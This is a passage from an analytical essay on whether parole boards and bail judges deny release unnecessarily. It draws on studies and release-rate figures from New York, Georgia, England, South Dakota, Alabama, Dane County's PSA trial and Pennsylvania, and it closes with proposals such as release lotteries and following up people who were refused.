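The board may not have been trying to rank people by risk, since New York law also lets it deny release because of the crime itself. A denial made for that reason can be unnecessary even if the board did not misjudge the person's risk.

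Laqueur and Copus looked for such motives by comparing crimes. Their data show how each conviction was related to the chance of release and, for people who got out, to the chance of an arrest within three years:

| Conviction | Chance of release | Any new arrest | Violent felony arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-degree rape | 10 points lower | 17 points lower | 4 points lower |
| Second-degree murder | 4 points higher | 25 points lower | 6 points lower |
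| Third-degree burglary | 3 points higher | 18 points higher | 4 points higher |

The board released people convicted of murder and people convicted of burglary about equally often, but about 1% of the released murderers were later arrested for a violent felony, compared with almost 12% of the burglars. Laqueur and Copus suggest that the board was either punishing the worst crimes or protecting itself from outcry if a released murderer killed again, but they cannot tell which from their data.

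Average arrest rates can differ between offence groups even when a board holds everyone to the same standard. Suppose a board releases everyone with a risk below 20%. If most of the murderers below that threshold have a risk near zero and most of the burglars have a risk just under 20%, the released murderers will have a lower average arrest rate. Laqueur and Copus recognise this problem but think it unlikely to explain such large gaps. Commissioners may also, at least for rape, have released only the people they had good private reasons to trust. The released group would then be safer than the people the board denied, and its low arrest rate would be a poor guide to theirs. Police also solve many sexual offences late or never, so arrest rates can understate reoffending.

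A board might also reasonably accept more burglaries to prevent a few murders. The researchers checked this using only people with known outcomes. Police arrested 21 of the 4,168 parolees for murder. If the board had instead released the 4,168 people with the lowest predicted risk of violence among the parolees and the expiry releases, 14 would have been arrested for murder. These numbers are too small to be conclusive, but they are no evidence that the board was especially good at avoiding murders.

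The more the board acts on other aims, such as retribution, the harder it is to call its denials errors of prediction, but the estimate of how many were unnecessary also becomes more reliable. That estimate uses predictions based on parolees, which go wrong when commissioners deny people because of signs of danger that the file doesn't record. If commissioners mostly deny people because of the crime itself, which the file does record, parolees are a better guide to the people who were denied.

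### What Georgia's parole board knew

Kuziemko found evidence that Georgia's parole board judged risk fairly well, although New York's results could give the impression that parole boards judge it poorly. Georgia's board chose a release date for each prisoner, and a board that predicts well should choose later dates for riskier people. It is normally hard to check whether a board does this, because people with later dates also serve longer, and time in prison appears to lower their risk.

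In March 1981 the governor ordered the prisons to make room for people from overcrowded local jails. On 18 March officials freed all nonviolent prisoners whose release dates, as set by the board, fell within roughly the next 12 months. Some left a few days early and others many months early. This let Kuziemko compare people who had served the same time but whom the board had intended to hold for different periods.

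Among 519 prisoners with sentences of up to six years, 36% returned to prison within three years. Among those who had served equal time, each additional month the board had intended them to serve was associated with a return rate 3.7 percentage points higher. If two prisoners had each served 12 months, but the board had planned to release one after 14 months and the other after 20, the second would be about 22 percentage points more likely to return. The 95% confidence interval for the monthly figure is wide, roughly 1 to 6 points.

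The board also used information that was missing from the data. Kuziemko adjusted for age, offence, earlier imprisonment, employment and the original sentence, and about three-quarters of the relationship remained, although the adjusted result is only weakly significant because the sample is so small. A risk score trained on those facts could not have reproduced the board's choices. A score that also used prisoners' misconduct and completed programmes might have come closer, but Georgia did not yet record these in its data.

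A larger sample from later years supports the same conclusion. If a board holds each person until their risk has fallen to a common level, recorded facts about these people should do little to predict who returns to prison after release. In Georgia, these facts predicted returns less well for people whose release date the board could choose freely than for people it had to release near the legal minimum or maximum. The facts still had some predictive power for people whose date the board chose freely, so the board had not used all the available information.

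These findings are compatible with those from New York. Kuziemko tested whether the board ranked people sensibly, and a board can do that while holding everyone too long. The mass release also involved nonviolent prisoners, most with sentences of about three years, for whom retribution probably mattered less than in New York's murder cases. But the Georgia findings are a reason not to assume that commissioners' private information is worthless.

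Laqueur and Copus ask whether parole boards are worth keeping, since releasing everyone at the minimum sentence would raise the predicted arrest rate only from 31% to 35%. That prediction assumes that prisoners would behave as they do now, and Kuziemko's work suggests they might not. From 1998, Georgia made people convicted of certain crimes serve at least 90% of their sentences, which left them little hope of parole. Compared with other prisoners, they then broke more rules, completed fewer programmes and returned to prison more often. GCN (2024) describes a later study of similar laws, in which the share of people returning within three years rose by 4.8 percentage points, or 23%. Automatic release at the minimum would also remove the incentive to earn parole, so arrests could rise by more than the model predicts.

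### Sex offenders whom English panels thought dangerous

The Parole Board for England and Wales has a narrower task than New York's. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Parole* (2025), it must be satisfied before releasing a prisoner that confinement is no longer necessary to protect the public. The seriousness of the crime is not a separate ground for refusal. The board's release rate has nevertheless been similar to New York's at its strictest. The board's chief executive told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that it had released about 23% of the nearly 100,000 prisoners it had reviewed in seven years (*The Evidence Base of Parole Board Decisions*, 2022).

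In Britain, *Reconviction Rates of Serious Sex Offenders and Assessments of Their Risk* (Hood, Shute and colleagues, 2002) directly tested parole board members' predictions about 192 men whom the board had considered for parole between 1992 and 1994. All had fixed sentences of at least four years, so they eventually left prison whatever the board decided, which largely avoids the problem of selective labels. The companion article, *Sex Offenders Emerging from Long-Term Imprisonment*, followed 162 men for four years and 94 for six.

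Every man convicted of a new sexual offence within four years had been identified as high risk by at least one panel member. But nine in ten of the men identified as high risk had no such conviction in that time. The members must therefore have identified about ten times as many men as were reconvicted. If six in every 100 men had been reconvicted, for instance, members would have identified about 60 as high risk. Counting a man as high risk when any one member thought so makes this pattern more likely.

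The ratings are not the same as denials, and nine in ten probably overstates how many of these men were safe. Stephen Shute, one of the researchers, told the Commons committee that sexual reconvictions are few at first and build up slowly over a long period, and many sexual offences never lead to a conviction. A panel might also decide that a one-in-ten risk of another serious sexual offence is too high to accept, even though most of the resulting denials would be unnecessary.

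Hood and colleagues also tried Static-99, a risk score based on fixed facts such as previous convictions. It wrongly labelled fewer men as high risk than the panel members did, but it missed more of those who reoffended. A stricter definition of "high risk" would have the same effect, so this difference alone does not show whether the score or the panel members predicted better.

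## Release rates and overrides in working systems

Maryland stopped paroling life prisoners after one killing in 1993. This may reflect a ratchet toward caution, but it is easy to fit a theory to a single case afterwards. A fairer test is to define what a ratchet should look like before examining release rates elsewhere. In the formal model, failures keep tightening the threshold for release and successes never loosen it. A fall in release rates after a notorious crime is therefore not enough to show a ratchet, because other processes would also produce one.

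| Explanation for a fall | What else should happen |
|---|---|
| Ratchet toward caution | The rate stays down in quiet years and drops again after the next failure |
| Temporary reaction | The rate returns to its old level without outside pressure |
| New members with different views | The rate moves when the membership changes, in either direction |
| Riskier applicants | The rate falls gradually, and applicants' risk scores rise |

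Fear of blame could lie behind the first two, and behind a governor's choice of new members as well.

### South Dakota

In 2024, 57% of South Dakota prisoners who had parole hearings won release, compared with 40% in the first part of 2026. Rooney (2026) reported these figures in *Parole on the decline in SD* and added that the decline had become sharper since a parolee shot a police officer in April.

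South Dakota Searchlight (2026) described the change as a 17% fall in the number of people granted parole. Rooney's percentages differ by 17 points, a 30% fall in the rate. Both descriptions could be right only if the number of hearings had grown by about 18%, so someone probably mistook percentage points for percent.

The decline began before the shooting on 27 April. An average for the year doesn't show how much of the decline came afterwards. If the board had granted 45% of cases from January to April and 30% in May and June, with equal numbers of hearings each month, the average would be 40%. A much smaller drop after April would give the same average if the rate had already been close to 40% in January.

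An earlier crime may also have contributed. Thirteen months before, another man on parole allegedly shot and wounded a Sioux Falls officer, according to South Dakota Searchlight. A fall in the release rate after each shooting would fit a ratchet well, but neither news account gives a rate for 2025, which would help to date the first fall. Local police had complained about parole for years, but the rate had not fallen steadily. South Dakota was one of only six states, out of 26 with comparable data, whose rate rose between 2019 and 2022, according to Davis Vanguard's *Parole Grant Rates Plummeted in Most States Since Pandemic Started*.

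The board may not have released the man accused of the April shooting. The South Dakota Department of Corrections' *Parole Supervision Updates* (2026) explains that people imprisoned for crimes committed after 1 July 1996 can leave on "presumptive parole", without a hearing, if they have met the requirements set by statute. The board mainly sees those who have not complied or who have broken the terms of an earlier parole. Ellis and Sneve (2022) found that most prisoners left by the presumptive route. The accused man got out in late 2024, about two years into a ten-year sentence for drug possession and theft, three years of which the court had suspended. If he left without a hearing, the board has become stricter with one group of prisoners because of a failure in another group, which would be a response to public alarm rather than to what it learned from its own decisions.

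The state also began sending more parolees back to prison. Parole agents wrote an average of 18 revocations a week in 2025 and 40 a week in April 2026. Governor Larry Rhoden announced a crackdown three days after the shooting, but revocation policy had begun to change about a week before the announcement, so the shooting did not cause the change.

More revocations could make a parole board progressively less willing to release people, because each one is recorded as a failure. When agents revoke parole more readily, past releases look worse even if parolees behave no differently. Among people returned to prison up to 7 May, 40% had drug possession as their most serious offence and 8% had aggravated assault. Suppose 10% of a group normally return within a year and agents then double the number of revocations. A board that counts any return as a failure and has a threshold of 15% would stop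 releasing people from that group.

Revocations can also lower the release rate even if the threshold stays the same. People who have broken parole must go before the board, and they are probably weaker candidates for release than the average applicant.

Some of the tightening has another stated purpose. The board began returning people to prison for six months instead of three. Dakota Free Press' *Doubling Parole Revocation Period Increases Short-Term Recidivism* (2026) quotes a state task force that endorsed the change because the shorter stays sometimes left no time for treatment.

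The public discussion was one-sided in the way the theory assumes. The county sheriff told reporters that the Sioux Falls jail was holding 112 parolees, nine of them charged with murder or manslaughter. About 3,800 people were on parole across the state that week. No official could count the prisoners who would have stayed out of trouble if the board had released them.

South Dakota therefore fits the start of a ratchet, but its rate fell too recently to tell whether it will recover in a quiet year.

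### Alabama

In January 2018, Alabama's parole board released Jimmy Spencer. Officials had rated him low-to-medium risk despite his long criminal history. That July, prosecutors charged him with killing two women and a seven-year-old boy. Cason attributed the fall in parole approvals over the following year to the public outcry, in *Ala. parole rate drops by half since Jimmy Spencer case*.

The Alabama Bureau of Pardons and Paroles' *June 2026 Monthly Statistical Report* (2026) gives the board's own figures. Fiscal years run from October to September.

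| Fiscal year | Parole decisions | Paroles granted | Parole rate | Pardon rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 6,998 | 3,847 | 55% | 73% |
| 2018 | 6,993 | 3,730 | 53% | 80% |
| 2019 | 4,446 | 1,368 | 31% | 79% |
| 2020 | 2,708 | 548 | 20% | 41% |
| 2021 | 4,232 | 648 | 15% | 27% |
| 2022 | 4,002 | 409 | 10% | 57% |
| 2023 | 3,791 | 312 | 8% | 59% |
| 2024 | 2,786 | 565 | 20% | 63% |
| 2025 | 2,562 | 589 | 23% | 67% |
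| 2026 (to June) | 2,214 | 455 | 21% | 76% |

The parole rate fell by 22 percentage points in fiscal 2019, the first full year after the killings. Leigh Gwathney became chair in October 2019, so the appointment cannot explain that fall. Under Gwathney the rate dropped another 23 points. Holmes (2024) cites a ten-week study by the American Civil Liberties Union in 2023, which found that Gwathney voted against parole 97.6% of the time, and always did so when the attorney general's office opposed release.

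Pardons are a useful comparison because the same board decides them and they mostly restore civil rights to people who are already free. In fiscal 2019 the parole rate fell sharply while the pardon rate barely changed, which suggests that the board was reacting to a crime by a parolee rather than becoming stricter overall. Both rates fell steeply over the next two years, which suggests that the new leadership played a part. The pardon rate then recovered under the same chair, but the parole rate kept falling, to 8%.

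Alabama's experience suggests that a state can become more cautious about releasing people even if no board member changes their mind, because officials can respond to a failure by appointing stricter members. The Alabama Attorney General's Office says the Spencer case led the attorney general and the governor to work with the legislature to overhaul the board in 2019.

Cam Ward, who directs the bureau that supervises parolees, has a different explanation. He told Alabama Daily News that the rate would never return to 50% because sentencing reforms had taken the easiest cases out of the prisons. Such a change could in principle lower the rate substantially. Suppose 300 of 1,000 applicants fall below the risk threshold, and the state stops imprisoning 200 of those 300. The board would then release 100 of 800, or 12.5%, instead of 30%, without becoming any stricter.

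Two facts suggest this was not the main cause. Reforms of that kind change a prison population over years, but the release rate fell from 53% to 31% in one year. A shortage of good candidates should also have lowered the share of applicants whom the state's parole guidelines favoured for release, yet that share was still about 80% in 2023, as Hrynkiw reported in *Ala. parole board accepts new guidelines, will allow inmates to submit videos*.

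The rate rose from 8% to 20% in fiscal 2024, while Gwathney was still chair, partly because the board heard about 1,000 fewer cases. If it had granted the same 565 paroles among the previous year's 3,791 decisions, the rate would have been 15%. The number of grants still rose by four-fifths, while critics were attacking the board for refusing too many people. Alabama Public Radio (2024) reported that legislators questioned Gwathney about the low rate at a tense meeting in October 2024.

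In July 2025 the governor replaced Gwathney with Hal Nash, a former jail administrator. The board granted 32.4% of requests at its next two hearings, up from 18.1% in June, but Alabama Political Reporter (2025) noted that Nash attended neither. The rate fell to 17% in October and was 21% over the nine months from October to June. Eight years after the killings, it was still about 40% of its level before them.

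Among the states with published figures here, Alabama comes closest to the predicted pattern, with a steep fall after one failure and only a partial recovery. However, 53% was an unusual rate for Alabama. The rate had climbed from 30% in 2013, according to Alabama Political Reporter (2021), and the title of Alabama Today's *Three Robert Bentley appointees increase Alabama parole rate to 54 percent* credits the rise to an earlier governor's appointees. This rise shows that the board could become more lenient as well as stricter.

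### Rates across the country

Reporters write about parole rates mostly where something has gone wrong, so South Dakota and Alabama are not a fair sample. Prison Policy Initiative's *Parole in Perspective* covers every state with discretionary parole and usable data. In 21 of those states, the grant rate was lower in 2023 or 2024 than in 2019, and in seven it was higher.

If each state had been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about once in 80 comparisons. But the states' changes were not independent, because all of them went through the pandemic, which altered who was in prison, which programmes prisoners could finish and how many hearings boards held. A five-year decline that started just before the pandemic is poor evidence of a lasting trend.

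Parole grant rates vary widely between states. Wyoming's board granted 76% of applications and North Dakota's 71%, while South Carolina's granted 4%. Rates above 70% are hard to explain if every board has been growing steadily more cautious for decades. Small prison populations and easier cases might partly explain them, and some boards' grants take effect only after the prisoner completes a programme. Still, the range suggests that the pressure toward caution is much weaker in some states than in others, or that something in those states regularly counteracts it.

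State totals also mix several causes, so comparing judges within a busy bail court would be a cleaner test. Suppose two judges in the same court are randomly assigned cases, so that their defendants are similar, and each releases 70%. One of them releases a defendant who then commits a murder. Over the next three months, that judge releases 62% of defendants and the colleague 68%. The colleague's change reflects whatever affected the whole court, such as press coverage or a new policy, so about six points of the first judge's fall are a personal reaction. If the gap closed within a year, the reaction was temporary. If the gap remained, and widened after the judge's next bad case, the pattern would be consistent with the ratchet.

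### New York's rise

New York's rate rose instead, from about 20% between 2012 and 2015 to 31% in 2017 and about 43% in 2018. The 2017 applicants were much like those of the year before, so the first part of the rise must have come mostly from a change in the board's standards.

It followed several years of public criticism. Laqueur and Copus describe a 2014 *New York Times* editorial that accused the board of ignoring prisoners' rehabilitation, and a 2016 investigation by the same newspaper. The investigation found that fewer than one in six Black and Hispanic men won release at their first hearing, compared with one in four white men. It also described heavy caseloads and cursory hearings. New members joined the board in 2017, and that September the regulation requiring the board to explain denials that go against the risk scores took effect.

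These changes came too close together to separate their effects using yearly rates. The regulation applied for only the last few months of 2017, so it cannot account for much of that year's average, but it may have contributed to the further rise in 2018. The new members are the most likely immediate cause of the first increase. Alabama's history supports this, since appointments there coincided with both rises and falls in the rate.

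New York is a clear counterexample to the claim that release decisions can only become more cautious. It also shows that critics can put pressure on a board without knowing counterfactual outcomes. Nobody could say which of the men refused in 2014 would have stayed out of trouble, but reporters could show from the records of denials that the board treated racial groups differently and heard cases hastily. Later critics similarly pointed to low risk scores among people denied parole.

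The rise in the release rate tests only one half of the ratchet, the idea that nothing loosens the threshold. The other half is that failures tighten it. A board that releases twice as many people will probably see more failures, so if this half is right, the release rate should then fall again. Laqueur and Copus's hearing records end in 2018, too early to show whether it did.

*New dashboard tracks shift in New York prison releases* (2026) reports that conditional release has since overtaken parole as the most common way out of prison. Parole's share of releases could have shrunk because fewer people applied, without the board becoming strict again. The board held 9,055 hearings in 2019 and 6,098 in 2023, according to Prison Policy Initiative. At a constant grant rate of 43%, that drop would have reduced the number of grants from about 3,900 to 2,600.

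### What boards publish about themselves

To guard against a ratchet, a board would need figures on its refusals as well as its failed releases. Few boards seem to publish much about either. South Dakota's steep decline in approvals became public when reporters covered a board meeting on 15 July 2026. The South Dakota Board of Pardons and Paroles' *Minutes, Meeting of the Board of Pardons and Paroles* (2026) record that members reviewed "monthly metrics" but give no numbers. Approvals have also dropped in Alaska, where the board offered little explanation at its annual public meeting, according to Smith's *Alaska parole rates are among the lowest in the nation* (2025).

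Alabama publishes far more, in a monthly report that breaks decisions down by sex, race and type of offence. In June 2026, the board granted parole to 14% of people convicted of violent crimes and 34% of those convicted of other offences. The report has a section on revocation hearings, which concern people the board released who may have failed, but no corresponding section on people the board refused who later left prison anyway.

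It does include a measure of how often the board agrees with its guidelines. The guidelines are a scoresheet on which a low total favours release. They add points for the seriousness of the original crime, so they are not purely a risk score, and the board can depart from them. In July 2025 the board made the guidelines stricter. It lowered the highest total that favours release from 7 to 5, and totals of 6 to 8 are now neutral. Hrynkiw reports that the least serious crimes now add one point instead of none, and that a new "very high" category, which includes all sex offences, adds four.

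| | 2023 | October 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines favoured release | about 80% | 13% |
| Board granted parole | 8% | 21% |
| Agreement between the two | at most 28% | 87% |
| Denials against the guidelines | at least 72% of cases | about 2.5% of cases |

The bureau publishes the 87% figure. The other figures in the last two rows follow from the rates above them, if the bureau counts every guideline result as favouring either release or denial. In 2023, agreement would have been highest if all the board's grants had gone to people the guidelines favoured. Even then, the board would have refused 72% of all applicants despite the guidelines favouring their release. In the later period, the board and the guidelines disagreed in 13% of cases, and the board granted parole eight percentage points more often than the guidelines suggested. Grants against the guidelines therefore made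 up about 10.5% of cases, and denials against them about 2.5%.

On this measure, refusals that went against the guidelines almost disappeared, and the board now looks slightly lenient. But its grant rate was 23% in fiscal 2025 and 21% afterwards, so the board mostly kept its practice and changed the standard by which others could judge it. Critics in Alabama and New York have cited disagreement with a score as evidence of needless refusals, but such disagreement is useful evidence only while the board does not control the score. Wang (2025) shows that West Virginia's board also grants parole far less often than its guidelines recommend, so it faces the same temptation to change them.

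When someone on probation in England and Wales is accused of one of a list of grave crimes, the Probation Service reviews how staff managed the case. These "serious further offence" reviews can reveal mistakes in release and supervision, but not needless refusals to release, because a prisoner whom the Parole Board has kept in a closed prison can't trigger one.

American parole boards face similar but less formal pressure. Governors appoint most board members, and the Vera Institute of Justice's *Parole 101* warns that political pressure and fear of backlash can affect the boards' decisions.

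### Overrides that leave people at liberty

Officials can sometimes make a cautious decision and still observe the outcome. In US federal probation, officers use a risk score to decide how closely to supervise someone, and they can override it by choosing a higher or lower level of supervision. A person whom an officer moves to closer supervision is still at liberty, so the records show whether police arrest them. Researchers can therefore evaluate overrides in both directions.

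Suppose the score puts 1,000 people at the low level, and officers move 100 of them up to the moderate level.

| | People | Arrested within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Low score, left at the low level | 900 | 90 (10%) |
| Low score, moved up by an officer | 100 | 15 (15%) |
| Moderate score | 500 | 150 (30%) |

The officers noticed a real difference in risk, since the people they moved up were arrested 1.5 times as often as the others with low scores. But the overrides made the classification less accurate, because these people's 15% arrest rate was five points from the rate for the low level and 15 points from the rate for the moderate level. An official can have useful private information and still overreact to it. In a detention system, the third column would be blank for these 100 people, so the officers could not discover that they had overreacted.

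However, closer supervision may prevent some crimes, in which case the 15% understates how risky these people would have been at the low level. An analyst can account for this by assuming a limit on what share of arrests supervision could prevent. If it prevents at most a third, the rate without it would have been at most 22.5%. At that upper limit, the rate is nearer to 30% than to 10%, and the override would have improved the classification. If supervision prevents at most a tenth of arrests, the rate would have been at most 16.7%, and the score's original level would still be the better fit.

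Supervision can also push the figures up, because officers who watch people more closely discover more violations. South Dakota's new Enhanced Compliance Unit, for example, supervises people such as sex offenders, violent offenders and repeat parole violators for at least 90 days. Each week, its agents make two personal contacts with each person and two with others who know them, and every two weeks they make a random home check. This is twice the contact that the state's rules require for intensive supervision. If the unit's clients return to prison more often than other parolees, the extra checks may be part of the reason. New arrests for crimes that victims report to the police would be a fairer measure than revocations, since they depend less on how closely an agent is watching.

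Findings from even a careful study of supervision levels would not apply directly to detention. Moving someone up a level means a few more appointments, so an officer may reasonably do it on weaker evidence than a judge needs to keep someone in jail. The people also differ, because most people whom judges consider too dangerous to release are not on a probation officer's caseload while that judgment stands.

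## Trials and audits that could reveal mistaken denials

A court can test whether it detains people needlessly by randomly choosing whom to release. The conduct of those released shows directly how similar people in detention would have behaved. An experiment that randomises only whether the judge sees a risk score leaves the outcomes of detained people missing, because the judge still chooses whom to release.

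Giving judges a risk score in randomly chosen cases can reveal some missing outcomes indirectly, by changing how many people go free. Suppose judges release 70 of every 100 defendants without a score and 75 with one, and failures rise from 14 to 15. If the score only added releases, one of the five extra people failed, and the other four would have been jailed unnecessarily without it. This calculation is impossible if the release rate stays the same. Officials may also ignore the advice. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes a large pilot that randomised caseworkers' access to a tool for choosing job programmes, and the caseworkers largely ignored its suggestions.

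### Random advice in Dane County

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe what they believe was the first real-world randomised trial of how a risk score affects judges' decisions. The trial ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 and tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses age and criminal history but not race or gender. The PSA rates the risks of missing a court date and of committing a new crime from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violence. A second formula combines these ratings with the county's policies to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which is release on a promise to return.

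Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence and nobody else could see them in advance, so prosecutors could not steer cases into one group.

PBS Wisconsin reported on a hearing at which the PSA score may have decided the outcome. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash bail from a man with three pending misdemeanour cases and a missed court date. The court official called it "a close call", followed the PSA and ordered a signature bond.

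Interim data cover 1,891 people, about 40% of the trial's cases:

| | Judge did not see the PSA (943) | Judge saw the PSA (948) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge ordered a signature bond | 705 (75%) | 705 (74%) |
| Judge set cash bail, formula favoured a signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Judge ordered a signature bond, formula favoured cash bail | 195 | 162 |

Seeing the PSA reduced judges' disagreement with the formula from 30% of cases to 24%. Disagreement fell in both directions, and the two changes offset each other, so the share of signature bonds hardly changed.

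*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) shows how to compare judges' accuracy with and without the PSA. Nobody knows how the people who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. But because cases were assigned at random, the groups with and without the PSA should contain the same share of people who would commit no new crime on a signature bond. Each of these people either gets a signature bond, in which case the records show that they succeed, or gets cash bail unnecessarily. If the PSA raises the share of recorded successes by one percentage point, it must lower the share of unnecessary bail orders by one point.

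The counts that Imai and colleagues published allow a rough version of this calculation:

| Per 100 cases | Without the PSA | With the PSA | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 22.4 | 21.3 | −1.1 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 52.4 | 53.1 | +0.7 |
| Unnecessary cash bail | unknown | unknown | −0.7 |

The PSA appears to have prevented 1.7 mistakes per 100 cases, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about nine fewer mistakes to six more. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using slightly updated data and a more refined method, also found no significant improvement.

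This method measures the change in unnecessary bail but not the total amount. Judges who did not see the PSA set cash bail for 238 people. Based on the trial alone, anywhere from about 6 to all 238 of those orders could have been unnecessary, and even the 6 could be due to chance.

### Was the formula too harsh?

The trial had no group in which the formula decided the case, but the formula's recommendation is known for everyone. Replacing the judge with the formula would change nothing where the two agree. Where the judge ordered a signature bond but the formula recommended cash bail, the records show how the person behaved. The outcome is missing only where the judge set cash bail but the formula recommended a signature bond.

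In the group without the PSA, there were 195 disagreements with a known outcome and 89 without. If 130 of the 195 people committed no new crime, the formula would have imposed unnecessary bail on all 130 and spared at most 89 others, so unnecessary bail orders would have increased by at least 41. The change in total mistakes is less certain because it depends on how the 89 would have behaved. The formula would also have required bail from the 65 people who did commit a crime, so total mistakes could have fallen by 24 if none of the 89 would have committed one, or risen by 154 if all of them would have.

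Ben-Michael and colleagues found that using the formula alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail, while the difference in failures after a signature bond was generally not significant. For new crimes, the formula's total error rate was significantly higher than the judges' among non-white people but not in the whole sample.

There is therefore good evidence that the formula was harsher than the judges, but whether it was worse depends on how bad an unnecessary bail order is. The judges were clearly preferable only if an unnecessary order is at least 1.78 times as bad as a new crime. Someone with those values would release anyone whose risk was up to 64%. In an earlier draft, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) put this minimum ratio at 0.35 for violent crime, which corresponds to a release threshold of about 26%. For someone with a threshold of 15%, the trial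 does not settle whether the judges or the formula did better on either outcome. The formula was not clearly preferable under any weighting.

A score can be useful even if the recommendations based on it are harsh. The county's policies helped determine which scores led to a recommendation of cash bail, so a more lenient cutoff might have produced fewer unnecessary orders. The researchers also gave the same facts to Llama 3, and it too was harsher than the judges, though a result from a 2024 language model is weak evidence about current ones.

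### The final results

Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report on the full trial. Judges moved modestly toward the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 58% got a signature bond when the judge did not see the PSA and 45% when the judge saw it. But 27% of people in the group without the PSA and 28% in the group with it committed a new crime. The researchers found no significant effect on violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

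Danser and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guesses. The first is that the PSA may have predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. The second is that bail may have made little difference to behaviour. The researchers estimated that only about 5% of people would fail on a signature bond but not with cash bail.

If that estimate is right, we can infer many of the missing outcomes. In the interim data, 238 people got cash bail from judges who did not see the PSA, and 185 of them committed no new crime. Bail could have prevented a crime by at most 5% of the 943 people whose judges did not see the PSA, or 47 people. At least 138 of the 238 would therefore have committed no new crime on a signature bond. If bail never causes crime, between 58% and 78% of the cash bail orders were unnecessary. Some people paid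 and went home, so an unnecessary order did not always lead to an unnecessary detention.

Before these results were available, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that county staff would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020, four years before the final report.

Dyevre's *Man and machine* (2026) reviews the research on risk scores in court and concludes that they have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. A policy that changes who goes free can be more informative. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, released more defendants after a set of reforms, with no increase in missed court dates or new charges. This suggests that many of the earlier detentions were unnecessary,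 although other changes in the same years could have hidden an increase.

### Forecasts for Pennsylvania's parole board

In 2008, after two parolees had shot and killed police officers, Pennsylvania's governor ordered a review that led to funding for better risk tools. The state's parole board then began using computer forecasts, and Berk (2016) evaluated their effect in *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions*. The model predicted whether each prisoner would be arrested for a violent crime, arrested for another crime or not arrested, and rated the reliability of each forecast.

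From July to December 2012, only some forecasts reached the board in time for the hearing. The delays seemed mostly unrelated to the prisoners, so Berk treated them as close to random. The one clear exception was that staff gave priority to people in prison for violent crimes, who made up 54% of those with a forecast and 34% of those without.

At first hearings, the board released 62% of prisoners without a forecast and 58% of those with one. The board generally released people convicted of violent crimes about 10 percentage points less often than others. If their share were 20 points higher in the group with forecasts, that group's release rate would therefore be about two points lower, half the gap. Berk concludes that the forecasts had no substantial effect on the overall rate.

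The forecasts may have changed who was released, most clearly by making decisions more cautious. Among prisoners without a violent conviction, the release rate for those with a reliable forecast of violent crime was 54% without the forecast and 39% with it. For those with a reliable forecast of no arrest, the rate was 70% without the forecast and 73% with it.

Berk also simulated how the board would have decided the cases that lacked a forecast if forecasts had been available. In the simulation, the board released 48% of the people it had actually denied and denied 17% of those it had released. Many of these reversals are probably errors in the simulation, so they are weak evidence of unnecessary denials. The simulation matched only about 70% of the board's real decisions, and it implies a release rate of about 70%, well above the board's actual rate of 58% with forecasts. Berk warns against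 taking the figures literally.

The results on rearrest are more striking. Berk compared 10,381 people released after first hearings between 2011 and 2013, looking for a sudden change when forecasts became available. Relative to no arrest, the odds of an arrest for a nonviolent crime fell by 19%, and the odds of an arrest for a violent crime fell by 34%. Given the starting odds Berk reports, this means the share of parolees arrested fell from about 35% to 30%.

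That is a large effect for such a small change in decisions. If the board had released 58 people instead of 62, denying release to four who would certainly have been arrested, the arrest rate would have fallen to about 30%. No real board could choose so perfectly. Either the forecasts changed many more decisions in both directions, or something else helped, such as a change in supervision. Berk knew of no such change but acknowledges the possibility.

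Even if the forecasts caused the whole fall in the arrest rate among parolees, the board may not have made fewer unnecessary denials, because that rate also falls when a board becomes stricter.

### A lottery near the threshold

Random release would provide the missing outcomes. Suppose a board denies parole to 400 people a year whose estimated risk is just above its threshold of 15%. It could release 100 of them by lottery. If 18 failed, the failure rate for the whole group would be about 18%, with a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 27%. Roughly 220 to 265 of the 300 people still in prison would not fail if released.

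The lottery should take place after the hearing. The 400 would then be people whom commissioners had decided to deny after using all the private information the commissioners had, and the result would test that decision. A lottery before the hearing would test only the risk score.

The main harm comes from the 18 failures, some of which could be serious. Choosing borderline cases limits this harm, because the arguments for release and denial are almost equally strong. A 15% threshold implies that one failure is as bad as 5.7 unnecessary denials. Under that weighting, the expected net harm of releasing someone with an 18% risk is a fifth of the harm of an unnecessary denial. For someone with a 40% risk, it is more than eight times as high. But a lottery near the threshold provides no evidence about people whose estimated risk is far above it, and the board may misjudge them most.

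Neither the Dane County trial nor the court orders described earlier released people by lottery. The closest existing practice to a lottery is the near-random assignment of bail cases to strict and lenient judges, which already makes some people's liberty depend on chance.

The strongest ethical objection is that the lottery could free someone the board had judged too risky to release, and that person could hurt someone who never agreed to take part in an experiment. Defenders can reply that the current system also harms people without their consent by keeping some in prison needlessly, and that no one would lose a release they would otherwise have received. A board could exclude people at risk of committing serious violence and stop the lottery if failures exceeded a set limit. A legal problem would remain, because New York's board may release only people who meet the statutory test. The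 lottery would have to be limited to those people or authorized by new legislation.

### Following up refusals and hearing cases again

Tracking people after their sentences expire requires no extra releases. Each year, a board could check arrest records for everyone it had refused parole who later left prison, then compare them with parolees who had similar risk scores. This would mainly take staff time. Laqueur and Copus did it for New York as a research project, so the records are adequate for the task.

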